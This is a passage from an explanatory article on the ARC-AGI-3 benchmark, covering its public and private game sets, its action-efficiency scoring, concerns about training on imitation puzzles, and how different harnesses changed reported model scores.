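The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, commissioned new games to avoid this problem. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark in which each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys.

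The benchmark has three sets:

- **Public:** 25 games that show what the benchmark is like. They are easier, and the foundation doesn't count scores on them as valid results.
- **Semi-private:** 55 games for testing commercial models. The models run on their developers' computers, so there is a small risk of leaks.
- **Fully private:** 55 games for the foundation's competition, available only to very few partners.

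The private games are deliberately harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, unlike held-out levels in Procgen. The designers also checked that the games differ from each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

The score depends on how many actions an agent needs. If a human baseline player completes a level in *h* actions and the agent in *a*, the agent gets $(h/a)^2$ for that level, with a cap on the credit for beating the human. Later levels count for more. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4% before the test cuts it off. Unlike a Procgen agent, the agent here is expected to learn during the test, but every exploratory move lowers its score.

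An agent with a low score may therefore still complete some levels. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, since the foundation kept only those games. A typical person would not necessarily solve them all.

According to the April revision of the paper, the best score at the March 2026 release was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July, ARC Prize's verified score for Claude Opus 5 was 30.16%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which appears to be the highest score in that set-up as of early October.

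### What a pretrained model has already seen

According to ARC Prize, agents can't memorize these games because the test set is hidden. This is probably true of the individual games unless they leak, but a model could still have been trained on very similar ones.

The foundation believes that this happened with its two earlier grid-puzzle benchmarks. Their test puzzles were private too, but resembled the public ones. A developer can ask a model to invent more puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these puzzles, little in the private set is new to the model, even if it has never seen a test puzzle.

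In its written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched numbers to colours as the benchmark's puzzles do, for example 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. The model had clearly learnt something about the benchmark. But the numbering is public, so this only suggests that the model had trained on millions of imitation puzzles, and it doesn't show how much its knowledge of the benchmark raised its score.

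In CoinRun, training on more generated levels reduced overfitting, but the foundation behind *ARC-AGI-3* treats much the same practice, training on imitations of its games, as a form of overfitting. Training on endless CoinRun levels is a good way to become skilled at CoinRun. *ARC-AGI-3*, however, is meant to measure how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar, and practice on imitations makes the games less unfamiliar.

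Using different mechanics in the private games makes such practice less useful but doesn't rule it out. Developers could generate games with many kinds of mechanics, and outsiders usually can't inspect their training data. Readers therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% reflects better general learning, practice on similar games, or both.

The generalization gap is hard to measure for a pretrained model because researchers often can't tell which tasks it has already seen. DiscoGen can hide its choice of test datasets, but many of those datasets are public, and a model may have learned in pretraining which algorithms work well on them. Goldie and colleagues plan a private version with datasets they haven't named publicly.

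### The software around the model

A language model needs additional software, called a *harness*, to play a game. The harness passes the model each new screen, carries out its chosen action and determines what it can remember from earlier turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the same model on the semi-private games:

| Harness | What it keeps between turns | Score | Cost of the test |
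|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | notes that the model chooses to keep | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | the model's internal reasoning, with long conversations condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

The second harness uses OpenAI's own system for managing this information. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with this harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum effort in the standard harness. Many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness, so the difference reflects a change of harness as well as a change of model.

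OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also did better when its reasoning was kept and long conversations were condensed. With these settings, it completed all six levels of one game, while no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

Astra's score on the standard harness is better for comparing it with other companies' models, because they all play under the same conditions. Its score on the other harness comes closer to showing what it can do with the memory functions OpenAI built for it. These functions are useful for many long tasks, so providing them isn't the same as giving the model hints about the games.

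Some harnesses do contain such hints, and the foundation excludes them from its official scores. Researchers at Duke University developed one for three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1% in a variant of a fourth game, but the score stayed at 0 in a fifth. The foundation concludes that success with specially built harnesses doesn't carry over to unseen games, but these two examples are less clear-cut, since the harness worked very well in one game it wasn't built for.

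Even a perfect score with an agreed harness would leave much untested. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize's organisers pointed out that the games are closed and deterministic and don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.
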